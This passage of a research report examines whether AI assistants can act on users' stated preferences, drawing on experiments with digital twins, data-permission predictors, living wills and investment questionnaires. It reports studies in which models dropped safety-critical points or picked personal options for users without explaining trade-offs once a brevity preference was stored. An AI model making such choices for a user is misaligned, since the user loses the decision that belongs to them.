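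In about a quarter of cases, Claude predicted one choice from a person's instructions and the opposite one from their past choices. When given both in these cases, it followed the instructions 67% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time in its own conflicting cases. Two assistants given the same information about a user could therefore buy different things for them.

### The same goal, different instructions

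People's instructions can also differ when they all want the same thing. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for AI agents that negotiated over a used Toyota Camry. A seller who failed to reach a deal could trade the car in for $18,000, and a buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between left both better off. At $19,000, the seller gained $1,000 and the buyer $3,000.

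Each participant wrote instructions for both roles and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonus rose with the amount their agents gained, so everyone had the same goal. Differences in taste therefore could not explain why some people's agents did better than others'.

According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the results still varied widely, if anything more than when people negotiated for themselves. Imas and colleagues report that participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation in how their agents did, although the agents had no information about them. A numerical representation of the instructions' text explained 63%. Using better AI models made little difference.

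Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". Participants in their test had money at stake, as in the lottery experiment, but they also needed a bargaining strategy, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that a participant described the goal badly. A researcher who compares what people's agents buy could mistake a difference in how well people write instructions for a difference in preferences, or for hypothetical bias.

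In December 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment closer to everyday shopping, *Project Deal*, in which Claude interviewed employees about which belongings they might sell and what they might want to buy. The employees' AI agents, with $100 each to spend, then made 186 deals with one another, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that participants were broadly satisfied and that 46% said they would pay for a similar service.

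The interviews collected stated preferences, and the deals were real. But being satisfied with a deal is different from having chosen it, and people may be less demanding when their employer supplies the money. The 46% figure also comes from a hypothetical question about payment, so the share who would really pay is probably lower.

### Digital twins predict other survey answers

A digital twin is an AI model that receives detailed information about one real person and tries to answer questions as that person would. Researchers and companies mainly want to use twins in place of survey respondents. An assistant that consults a profile needs a similar ability, because it must infer from its user's old answers what they would want in a new situation.

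The evidence on digital twins is less encouraging than the evidence on lotteries. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and other traits. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared their answers with those of their twins on 164 outcomes.

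| Information behind the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None; answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None; answers from the AI model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. This measure makes weak predictions look good, since even random answers score 0.629.

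The correlation is more informative for an assistant because it shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. A correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given only age, sex, income and a few similar facts.

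Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got better results with twins in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions. Across 60 ways of building the twins, the best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590. One possible reason the correlation was higher than in Peng and colleagues' work is that these twins predicted answers within a single survey, where the questions may be more closely related, while Peng and colleagues used entirely new studies.

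In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that digital twins can reproduce average effects while giving little information about which people differ from the average. They point out that randomly reassigning the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged. Such errors may not matter to a manufacturer forecasting dishwasher sales, but they would matter to a user whose assistant chose a dishwasher based on someone else's preferences.

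The type of outcome the twins predicted matters even more for hypothetical bias. Peng and colleagues' example outcomes include willingness to share an article and likelihood of applying for a job. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested their twins on survey answers. If someone says in a survey that they would pay $120 for a quiet dishwasher but would really pay $60, a perfect twin would also predict $120. An assistant that relied on this prediction to shop would overspend, even though the twin would score as highly accurate.

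Economic games, in which players make decisions such as how to divide money, come closer to real behaviour. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe work by Park and colleagues (2026), who built twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. Park and colleagues divided each twin's score by how well the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the twin predicts 68%, the adjusted score is 0.85. The twins scored 0.83 on a general survey of attitudes and 0.66 on economic games. The games differ from the survey in many ways besides how real the choices are, so the drop does not measure hypothetical bias.

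### An assistant that learned from scenarios

The closest working example of a scenario-based profile concerns privacy. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. In each scenario, the assistant needed data to complete a task, such as a social security number to retrieve tax details. For each piece of data, participants could always share it, share it this time but be asked again, withhold it this time but be asked again, or never share it.

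Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict these answers. It combines a person's answers to other scenarios with the answers of people who responded similarly, and gives a confidence score with each prediction.

| Test | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No earlier answers, only demographics and general attitudes | 66.9% |
| Earlier answers from one to four scenarios | 77.7% |
| All available earlier answers | 85.1% |
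| All available earlier answers, most confident 25.9% of predictions only | 94.4% |

Giving the model a few earlier answers clearly helps. But 5,244 of the 7,563 answers in the test were "always share", so a rule that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the model was without earlier answers. With all available earlier answers, the model still shared about 15% of the items that people had said never to share.

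The test also left out the answers people were least settled on. It used only "always" and "never", which made up about 45% of answers about data the task needed. In the other cases, people wanted the assistant to ask again. The errors on payment details are a particular concern for shopping, because the model refused 87.5% of the requests for these details that users had said they would always allow.

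Most importantly, the model was tested against people's other answers to the same kind of scenario. The 85.1% result shows that people's answers follow a pattern within an 18-minute session. It doesn't show that the model would make the decisions people make when a real shop asks for their data. These participants may, like the students in Norberg and colleagues' experiment, disclose more than they say they would. If so, an assistant that predicted every scenario answer correctly would withhold data that its users would hand over.

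The way Wu and colleagues asked their questions could have widened that gap. They began with questions about privacy to make participants more conscious of it, hoping to bring out the attitudes people have in real life, but this may have made participants more cautious than usual. The imaginary assistant's requests also influenced participants in the other direction. When it asked for data it didn't need and participants believed the data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Some of the "yes" answers in the training data may therefore reflect trust in the assistant rather than a settled preference about the data.

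The same caution applies to questions about how much an assistant should do alone. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. People were more willing to delegate travel and communication tasks than tasks involving their health, and they stated what they would pay for the service. A developer could use such answers to choose default settings, but the respondents were judging imagined services and prices.

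### Unpaid valuations in AI training

Hypothetical answers can also affect an AI model before it has any particular user. Developers often train models on the choices of labelers, who compare two responses and pick the better one. These choices don't show how much better the chosen response is, so correcting dangerous medical advice and fixing a spelling mistake each count as one win.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tried to solve this by asking labelers the most they would pay to get the better response. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments from five labelers, who never had to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that real payments would be ideal, but justify the unpaid version by citing Murphy and colleagues' 2005 meta-analysis for the claim that paid and unpaid answers are "not majorly dissimilar".

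That is a generous reading of a study with a mean bias ratio of 2.60, though the median was much lower.

The overstatement may do little harm here, though. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for how widely each labeler's amounts vary, so doubling every amount would not change a labeler's effect on training. Exaggeration would cause a problem if labelers overstated larger improvements by a larger factor, as Murphy and colleagues' results suggest they might. Suppose two improvements are worth $1 and $4 to a labeler, who says $1.50 and $10. The larger improvement then appears 6.7 times as valuable as the smaller one instead of four times, and training would give it too much weight.

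In a small test, Whitfill and Slocum checked whether the stated amounts helped identify which of two models a labeler preferred overall. Training with the amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, versus 83% for ordinary comparisons. The amounts therefore contain useful information about how much people care. But the labelers' overall preferences were unpaid judgments too, so the test can't show whether the amounts match what people would actually pay.

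### Errors that the model adds

Even an accurate profile can lead to the wrong purchase if the AI model gives its entries the wrong weights. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three AI models choose between hotel rooms for a user. The researchers used a logit model like the one at the start of this report to estimate how much each AI model was implicitly willing to pay for each feature. The table compares some of the results, in Hong Kong dollars, with values from an earlier study of hotel guests. The AI models had no information about the user, and all three are older than today's leading models.

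| Feature | Hotel guests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 264 | 116 | 511 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 849 | 1,349 | 1,874 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 439 | 712 | 1,616 |

All three AI models valued the view less than the guests did, and the club and free cancellation more. The guests' values also came from a choice experiment, so they may not match what guests would really pay. But hypothetical bias in the guests' values could not easily explain why the models' values were lower for the view and several times higher for another feature.

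The wording of the options explains part of the difference. The club's description was longer than the others because it mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues removed these details, Llama's implied value for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A hotel could exploit this by describing its extras at length. An assistant might also give more weight to a long entry in a user's profile than to a short one, though Reusens and colleagues didn't test that.

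Information about the user had even larger effects. When the user was on a business trip and the company was paying and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible, Gemini's implied value for club access rose to HK$92,562. The figure is so large because it is calculated by dividing by the weight of price, which hardly affected the choice. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, whatever the other one offered.

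Ignoring the price is reasonable when a company has agreed to pay, so the result is not evidence that AI models choose more expensive options for users who merely seem wealthy. Showing this would require a test in which users pay for themselves and differ only in signs of wealth, such as job or neighbourhood.

Past choices can have a similar effect. When the only information about the user was that they had taken the more expensive room three times, the implied value of club access rose to between 6 and 10 times its original level. This could make hypothetical bias worse. A user who gives price little thought in three imaginary choices might pick the more expensive option each time. If an AI model treated those answers like past bookings, it could infer that the user hardly cares about price.

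Errors in what the user says and in how the AI model uses it can also cancel out. Suppose a user would really pay $60 for a quiet dishwasher but said $120, and the model gives quietness half the weight the profile implies. The assistant would then act as if quietness were worth $60 and buy the right machine. A model that followed the profile exactly would buy the wrong one. The purchase alone can't show whether the profile was accurate.

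### When a true preference goes too far

An AI model can also apply a stored preference to situations the user never had in mind. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 questions about everyday decisions in areas such as health, money and safety. Each question had two or three critical points that a good answer should include. In one condition, the model's stored notes about the user contained the line "Prefers short, simple answers". The table shows the share of answers that left out at least one critical point.

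| Model | Without the preference | With the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. But short answers can be complete. When someone with an attached garage asked where to put a generator, Gemini's 23-word answer included the warning to keep it at a distance.

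The stored preference also led some models to make personal decisions for the user. Twenty of the questions had no single right answer, such as whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children. With the preference stored, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers, DeepSeek in 33%, and GPT-6 Luna in only 3%. The models almost never did this when the preference was absent.

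A user who asks for short answers may sincerely want them and still want to know about carbon monoxide. The error lies in how the model applies the preference, so making the original question more realistic would not prevent it. Cahyono had the models first list what the user needed to know, without seeing the profile, and then adapt the answer to the user. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than telling the model not to leave out important information.

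### A direct test of hypothetical bias in assistants

A small change to Ellis and Huang's experiment could isolate the effect of hypothetical answers. One group would make the first 13 choices knowing that an assistant would later use them to make choices for real money. The other group would answer the same questions believing they were purely hypothetical. Everyone would then make 13 new paid choices, and the same AI model would predict those choices from the earlier answers.

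If the match rate were 74% for the group with money at stake and 68% for the group answering hypothetically, the six-point difference would be due to the hypothetical questions, since the groups would differ in no other way. The direction of the assistant's errors would then show whether the hypothetical answers were biased, for example towards risk, or only less careful.

Such a test would need roughly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, judging by how much match rates varied between people in Ellis and Huang's experiment. Replacing the lotteries with household goods that participants buy with their own money would also be worthwhile, since an assistant is more likely to buy household goods than lottery tickets.

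## How have living wills and investor questionnaires served as guides for others?

Relatives and investment firms acted on people's answers about imagined situations long before AI assistants did. A relative may use a living will to decide on treatment for a patient who can no longer decide, and an automated investment adviser uses a risk questionnaire to choose a client's portfolio. In the main trial of living wills, relatives who had read a patient's answers predicted the patient's wishes no better than relatives who hadn't. Investors' answers are only weakly related to the risks they take with their money.

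### Two kinds of living will

In a living will, or advance directive, people record what care they would want if they became too ill to decide. If that happens, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for them and is normally expected to choose what the patient would have chosen.

On a scenario-based form, people say which treatments they would accept in particular illnesses, such as a ventilator if they were in a coma and unlikely to wake. On a value-based form, they describe what matters to them, for example that they would rather be free of pain than live as long as possible. Scenario answers are clear but cover only the illness described, while value statements apply to any illness but the surrogate must work out what they imply. A user who picks one of two dishwashers in a questionnaire gives a scenario answer, and one who writes "I care more about quiet than price" makes a value statement.

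Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested whether scenario-based or value-based directives help surrogates. They recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each of whom named a surrogate, usually a spouse (62%) or a child (29%). They divided the pairs at random into five groups. In the control group, surrogates had no directive to read. In the other four, surrogates read one of the two kinds of directive, filled in by the patient, and either discussed it with the patient or did not.

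Each surrogate predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined illnesses. Neither living will form significantly improved the surrogates' accuracy for any illness or treatment, with or without discussion.

When the patient had never written a directive before, pairs who talked it over did feel more comfortable and thought the surrogate understood the patient better. A long set-up interview with an AI assistant might likewise make users feel well understood without improving the assistant's predictions.

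With about 80 pairs in each group, the trial could have missed a small improvement. A later Portuguese trial with 58 pairs, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, did not rule this out. Agreement improved on 8 of 12 questions after a doctor-led discussion and on 3 of 12 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What counts as a correct prediction

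Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 imagined situations and 19,526 predictions. Surrogates were right 68% of the time.

Researchers who study surrogate accuracy count a surrogate's prediction as right when it matches what the patient said about the same imagined situation. They use this standard because they can't find out what incapacitated patients want. Their studies therefore measure how much information is lost between patient and surrogate, and can't detect hypothetical bias. A surrogate who predicts that a patient would refuse a ventilator is counted as right if the patient said so beforehand, even if the patient would accept one when struggling to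 breathe.

Both errors affect the final decision. Suppose the surrogate matches the patient's answer with probability a, and the answer matches what the patient would really want with probability b. If the errors are independent and the choice is yes or no, then:

P(surrogate matches the real wish) = a·b + (1 − a)·(1 − b)

Suppose a surrogate predicts a patient's answers correctly 68% of the time, and those answers match the patient's real wishes 80% of the time, which is an invented figure. The surrogate would then match the real wish 61% of the time, including cases in which the two errors cancel out. Even a surrogate who predicted every answer correctly would match it only 80% of the time.

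### When patients face the real decision

*A prospective study of preferences and actual treatment choices in ALS* (Albert et al., 1999) compared patients' early wishes with their later treatment. ALS gradually paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing and swallowing. The researchers asked 121 patients about two treatments early in the disease and then followed them for a median of 12 months.

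| Treatment | Later use among patients who had found it acceptable | Later use among patients who had not been in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck) | 20% | 3.4% |
| Feeding tube into the stomach | 48.5% | 8.1% |

The early answers were clearly informative. Most patients who had found a tracheostomy acceptable did not have one during the study, but some may not have needed it yet. The patients who had been against a treatment and then had it are more revealing. The percentages imply that about 7 of the roughly 23 patients who received a feeding tube had not been in favour of one, so a surrogate who followed their early answers would have refused it.

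*Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* describes a similar reversal. A 64-year-old woman refused invasive ventilation, then agreed to a tracheostomy when her breathing suddenly got worse. She lived for another 40 months. Such reversals may reflect hypothetical bias, but they could also be real changes of mind, since months had passed and the disease had advanced.

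Reviews disagree about how often patients' wishes change. *Stability of end-of-life preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same in 17 of 24 studies, and that changes in preferences had no consistent link to changes in health. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies and found that in 10 of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

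Some of that difference may come from how the researchers counted. Murali and colleagues classed a patient as unstable after a single change, and studies with more interviews found more instability. If people randomly gave an atypical answer 10% of the time, 18% of them would appear to have changed their minds after two interviews and 52% after seven, even though their wishes had stayed the same.

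Other changes follow a pattern. Soon after coming home from hospital, older people wanted less life-sustaining treatment than before their stay, but several months later their wishes had returned to near the earlier level. A living will written soon after a hospital stay could therefore record a temporary wish. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated most of their care preferences about as important after an illness as before. But the preference they ranked first was unstable, and the importance they gave to extending life, which many of these decisions depend on, was less stable than most.

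### An AI predictor of patients' wishes

Some patients have no relative to decide for them, and relatives who do decide are often wrong. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), Rid and Wendler formally proposed a statistical model in 2014. It would use large surveys to predict a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, gender and religion. Critics objected that a decision about one person should rest on that person's own values, not those of similar people.

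In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version meant to meet this objection. Developers would further train a large language model on material by or about the patient, which could include emails, past treatment decisions, answers to questions about imagined illnesses, and choice experiments. They could give medical material more weight than, say, a shopping history by repeating it more often in training. The model would then predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to reach the decision, and how sure they would be.

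Earp and colleagues argue that the predictor would need to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates, whose accuracy they place around chance. That estimate seems low given the 68% in the review by Shalowitz and colleagues, although always predicting the more common answer might also beat chance. Earp and colleagues concede that people may choose differently in real situations, partly because they give socially desirable answers to hypothetical questions, but note that surrogates and living wills have the same problem.

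Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to the proposal's many critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Biller-Andorno and colleagues doubted that language models are accurate enough for hospitals. Starke and Jox warned that a model might fall back on the majority view in its original training data when the patient held the opposite view. Others pointed out that people's social media posts show the life they want others to see. Earp and colleagues answer that researchers should settle the technical questions by building and testing predictors, and should compare the predictors with fallible relatives instead of demanding certainty.

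That answer is weaker against the objection in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that a model might predict what someone now thinks about a future illness but not what they will want once they have it. A predictor could reproduce survey answers more accurately than any relative and still be wrong about the woman with ALS.

Tests so far have used survey answers or imagined scenarios. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used richer personal information. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the best result was 70.6%. This is close to the 68% for surrogates in earlier studies, though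 the questions differed.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train an AI agent to speak for them. The five hypothetical scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. People agreed with the agent on resuscitation 86.7% of the time, which would be 65 of 75 decisions if everyone considered all five scenarios.

Earp and colleagues suggest a more realistic test with people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers would compare predictions based on older data with what these people want shortly before they lose that ability and, if they recover, afterwards. This would show whether predictions stay accurate when illness changes what people want, although many of the answers would still be about treatments the patients did not yet face.

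### From a risk questionnaire to a portfolio

An automated investment adviser, or robo-adviser, typically works in four steps:

1. The client answers questions about their finances, goals and attitude to risk.
2. Software turns the answers into a score and the score into a risk class.
3. The firm assigns the client the standard portfolio for that class, with a set share in stocks.
4. The software trades at regular intervals to keep the portfolio close to that share.

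*To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Ross, 2019) summarises Tertilt and Scholz's study of 13 robo-advisers in Germany, Britain and the United States. The firms asked different questions, some of which had no effect on the risk assessment. A client could therefore answer those questions carefully and accurately without changing the advice.

With standard portfolios, the same wrong answer also affects some clients more than others. Suppose a firm puts clients who score 11 to 17 points in a portfolio with 60% stocks, and those who score 18 or more in one with 90%. A client scores 18, including four points for saying they would hold on if the market fell. In a real fall they would sell, an answer worth one point, so their score should have been 15. If they invested $50,000 and stocks fell by 40%, they would lose $18,000, compared with $12,000 in the 60% portfolio, assuming the rest of each portfolio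 kept its value. A client who scored 17 and made the same mistake would still be in the right portfolio, because their correct score would be 14.

Regulators require firms to check that investments suit their clients. *Reconciling Self-Assessed with Psychometric Risk Tolerance* (Mazzoli and Palmucci, 2023) describes the main rules. The European Union's MiFID directives require firms that give investment advice to assess whether a client's portfolio is suitable. In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokers, requires them under Rule 2111 to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the client. Neither sets a standard questionnaire. Italian firms ask between 21 and 66 questions, but usually only one about risk preference.

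In its 2022 guidelines, the European regulator ESMA advises firms not to rely on clients' ratings of their own risk tolerance. It suggests using graphs or specific figures to ask clients how they would react if their portfolio lost value. These questions are more concrete but still hypothetical. The paid and unpaid gambles described earlier suggest that clients' answers may be too bold when large sums are at stake.

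### Do investors act as they answered?

Mazzoli and Palmucci compared questionnaire scores with the actual holdings of 2,348 clients of a large Italian bank. The clients rated their own risk tolerance in a single question and also answered a well-established 13-question test. The riskiness of their portfolios correlated about equally with the self-rating (0.297) and the test (0.290), and each measure accounted for only about 9% of the variation in risk between portfolios.

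The two scores also differed from each other. On a scale from 0 to 10, 76% of clients rated their risk tolerance higher than their test score, and across the whole sample self-ratings were about one point higher on average. This gap is not hypothetical bias, since neither score depended on a real choice.

The weak link between clients' stated risk tolerance and their holdings isn't a clean measure of hypothetical bias either, because people's portfolios also depend on their income, their goals and how well they understand what they own. Nearly half of these clients said they left investment decisions to the bank's adviser. The bank had to take clients' stated risk tolerance into account when advising them, which may have made the link stronger than it would be for investors choosing alone.

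A market fall is a better test because investors then face the decision that many questionnaires describe. Swedroe, an investment writer who summarised research on Canadian investors and their advisers, reports that investors often act against their answers. To correct for this, a designer would need to know how often this happens and whether investors sell or buy more than they said they would.

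### What carries over to AI assistants

An assistant's user has several advantages over a patient or an investor. The entries for assistants below are inferences from how people shop.

| | Living will | Investor questionnaire | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | A few decisions, often near death | Regular trades, but rare large falls | Weekly for groceries, once in many years for a dishwasher |
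| Feedback | Usually too late for the patient to use | Slow, and mixed with luck | Quick, if the user sees the alternatives |
| Reversibility | Often none | The client can change portfolio but may not recover a loss | Often possible through returns, but not for a non-refundable trip |
| Chance to object | None once the patient is incapacitated | At any time | At any time, if the assistant asks |

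Groceries are therefore the easiest case. If a profile exaggerates how much a user cares about organic food, the user can reject a few expensive items and the assistant can adjust. Dishwashers and apartments are more like investments, because the user may get only one chance to notice the error. Feedback can also be misleading, because people may be satisfied with a choice that doesn't suit them. An investor with too much in stocks may be pleased with the portfolio while the market rises, and a user who never sees the $600 dishwasher may be pleased with the $690 one.

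Ballantyne and Style, commentators whom Earp and colleagues discuss, suggest using a predictor to draft a living will that people could correct while still able to. An assistant could similarly show users what it would buy for them, with prices and alternatives. Users could then notice where the assistant had misread what they said, but they would be less likely to notice their own exaggerations, because approving a dishwasher they don't yet need is another hypothetical choice.

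## Should an assistant follow what people say or what they do?

A bias ratio treats the real choice as correct. That is reasonable when someone is buying a dishwasher, but less so when someone says they want to stop smoking and keeps buying cigarettes. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) call a person's actual interests their normative preferences, which can differ from both what they say and what they choose. Whether an assistant should follow what a person says or what they do depends largely on why the two differ.

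### The case for following choices

Someone who pays for a thing gives up whatever else the money would have bought. A user in a shop who chooses the $600 dishwasher over a quieter one for $690 has decided that quiet is worth less to them than the other things $90 can buy, a comparison they didn't have to make in the questionnaire. Choices also predict later choices well, and in the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang they did so slightly better than written instructions.

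Autonomy is another reason to follow what people do. An assistant that disregards what its user buys has to rely on somebody's opinion of what would be better for them, and that opinion may come from a company with products to sell. Beshears and colleagues believe that choices are often a misleading guide to what people want, yet write that they would take consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation".

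The best reply is that an assistant can predict people accurately and still serve them badly. If it perfectly predicted a smoker's shopping and bought the same things, it would keep them supplied with cigarettes. Beshears and colleagues cite a survey from 2000 in which 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to. Many of these people had acted on their wish to quit, but a record of their purchases would barely show it.

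### When a choice is a poor guide

Beshears and colleagues describe five circumstances in which choices are especially likely to depart from people's interests. Their evidence comes mostly from saving and borrowing. The shopping examples in the last column are inferences.

| Circumstance | Evidence | Possible example in a purchase history |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | At four firms, 25–43% of new employees joined the retirement plan when they had to sign up, and 86–96% when they had to opt out | A subscription the user never got round to cancelling |
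| Complexity | For every 10 extra funds on offer, participation in retirement plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower | The first phone plan on a long list |
| Little experience | New credit card holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones | A first tent |
| Marketing | Some funds that track the same share index charge about ten times as much as others, and better service doesn't explain it | A branded painkiller with the same ingredient as a cheap one |
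| Costs now, benefits later | Two thirds of employees surveyed at one firm said they saved too little; a third of these planned to save more within two months, and almost none did | Snacks ordered late at night |

When costs come before benefits, people can answer honestly and still do something else. Beshears and colleagues use a model in which a person gives full weight to what happens now and half weight to everything later. Suppose a gym session costs 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit afterwards. The session is then worth:

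Planned for next week: ½·6 − ½·4 = +1

Today: ½·6 − 4 = −1

A person plans to attend a session in a week's time but stays at home when the day comes. A researcher who compared the plan with the attendance record could mistake the difference for hypothetical bias. But this person would still have chosen the session if they had to commit a week ahead with money at stake. The difference comes from the delay, so adding real consequences to the early question would not remove it.

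### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had contained salad, the host could safely have refilled it.

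Their model gives each user an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a thoughtful side, which looks ahead. Take someone watching short videos. After each one, there is a probability p that it hooks the impulsive side, so that the user watches another without deciding to. There is a probability q that the thoughtful side still wants more. Each video the user wants is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. On average:

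Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos the user wanted, and the second covers the extra ones. Here are the results for q = 0.8, v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Chance of being hooked (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 8 | −0.5 |

A platform whose success was measured by the number of videos watched would count an increase from six videos to seven as progress, even though the user's benefit fell by two thirds. At p = 3/4, the user's thoughtful side is better off avoiding the platform altogether, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly quit.

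In the same model, behaviour is a good guide when none of the options is very tempting and all are about equally valuable. Dishwashers, like salad, are not very tempting, since hardly anyone buys one on impulse.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) assume, but don't show, that the thoughtful side's wishes are the person's real ones, and this is the weak point of their argument. They acknowledge that automatic choices can be better than deliberate ones when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable setting. For example, a shopper may judge what the family will eat better when filling a basket without thinking than when writing a meal plan.

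*The Inversion Problem* also describes an imaginary smart pantry, much like a shopping assistant, that tracks what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he or she buys only small bags. The pantry detects how fast these run out and orders bigger ones. Buying small bags and emptying them were both real choices, so a designer who decided to follow what people do would still have to choose which one to learn from.

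### Should behaviour be replaced with statements?

In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue that algorithms trained on behaviour pick up habits and biases that people would not endorse. One example is an audit of Facebook, described in more detail in *The Inversion Problem*. Facebook's feed, built on quick reactions, ranked posts by friends from other ethnic groups below those by friends from the user's own, even after the researchers allowed for the user's interest in the content. When asked, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. People choose new friends more carefully, and the algorithm that suggests them did not show the same pattern. This is good evidence that haste matters, though users may also have given the answer that sounded fair.

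Morewedge and colleagues suggest collecting data on both what people say and what they do, and looking for places where the two diverge. They don't recommend relying on statements alone, because people often can't explain their own preferences. A developer who followed this advice would investigate a gap between a profile and a purchase history rather than automatically correct the profile.

One large experiment compared the two approaches directly. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained one algorithm to predict which news articles people actually wanted to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. The first was more likely to suggest a paternity scandal, and the second personal finance tips. Among the 2,504 participants for whom the two algorithms disagreed, the results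 were:

| | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |

People in the second group also said they would pay 19% more per month for the service, but nobody had to pay, so this answer is open to hypothetical bias too. The only behaviour measured was whether people chose to read the article, and they were more likely to read about the scandal. Someone who doubts that people's stated ideals reflect their interests has the same reason to doubt their statement that finance tips left them better off. A more convincing test would follow people for months and record whether they kept using the service.

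### Aiming at something other than preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption behind both options, that an assistant's job is to satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and their situation, so preferences change with context and over time, and sometimes people have no settled preference. They say an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, much as a professional meets the standards of a role. It would avoid assuming that a preference from one context applies in another, leave hard choices to the user, put the user's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and respect other people.

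A defender of preferences could reply that the assistant should follow the preferences the user would have after learning more and thinking longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but argue that it fails when someone's values change without their becoming any better informed, as when a person adapts to an oppressive or addictive environment.

A more practical objection is that somebody has to write the standards, and a user may trust their own shopping habits more than a developer's idea of good assistance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards, but shoppers have no such agreement yet. The disagreement matters less for everyday purchases, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that matching preferences is adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh quality against price.

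### Fair Trade coffee

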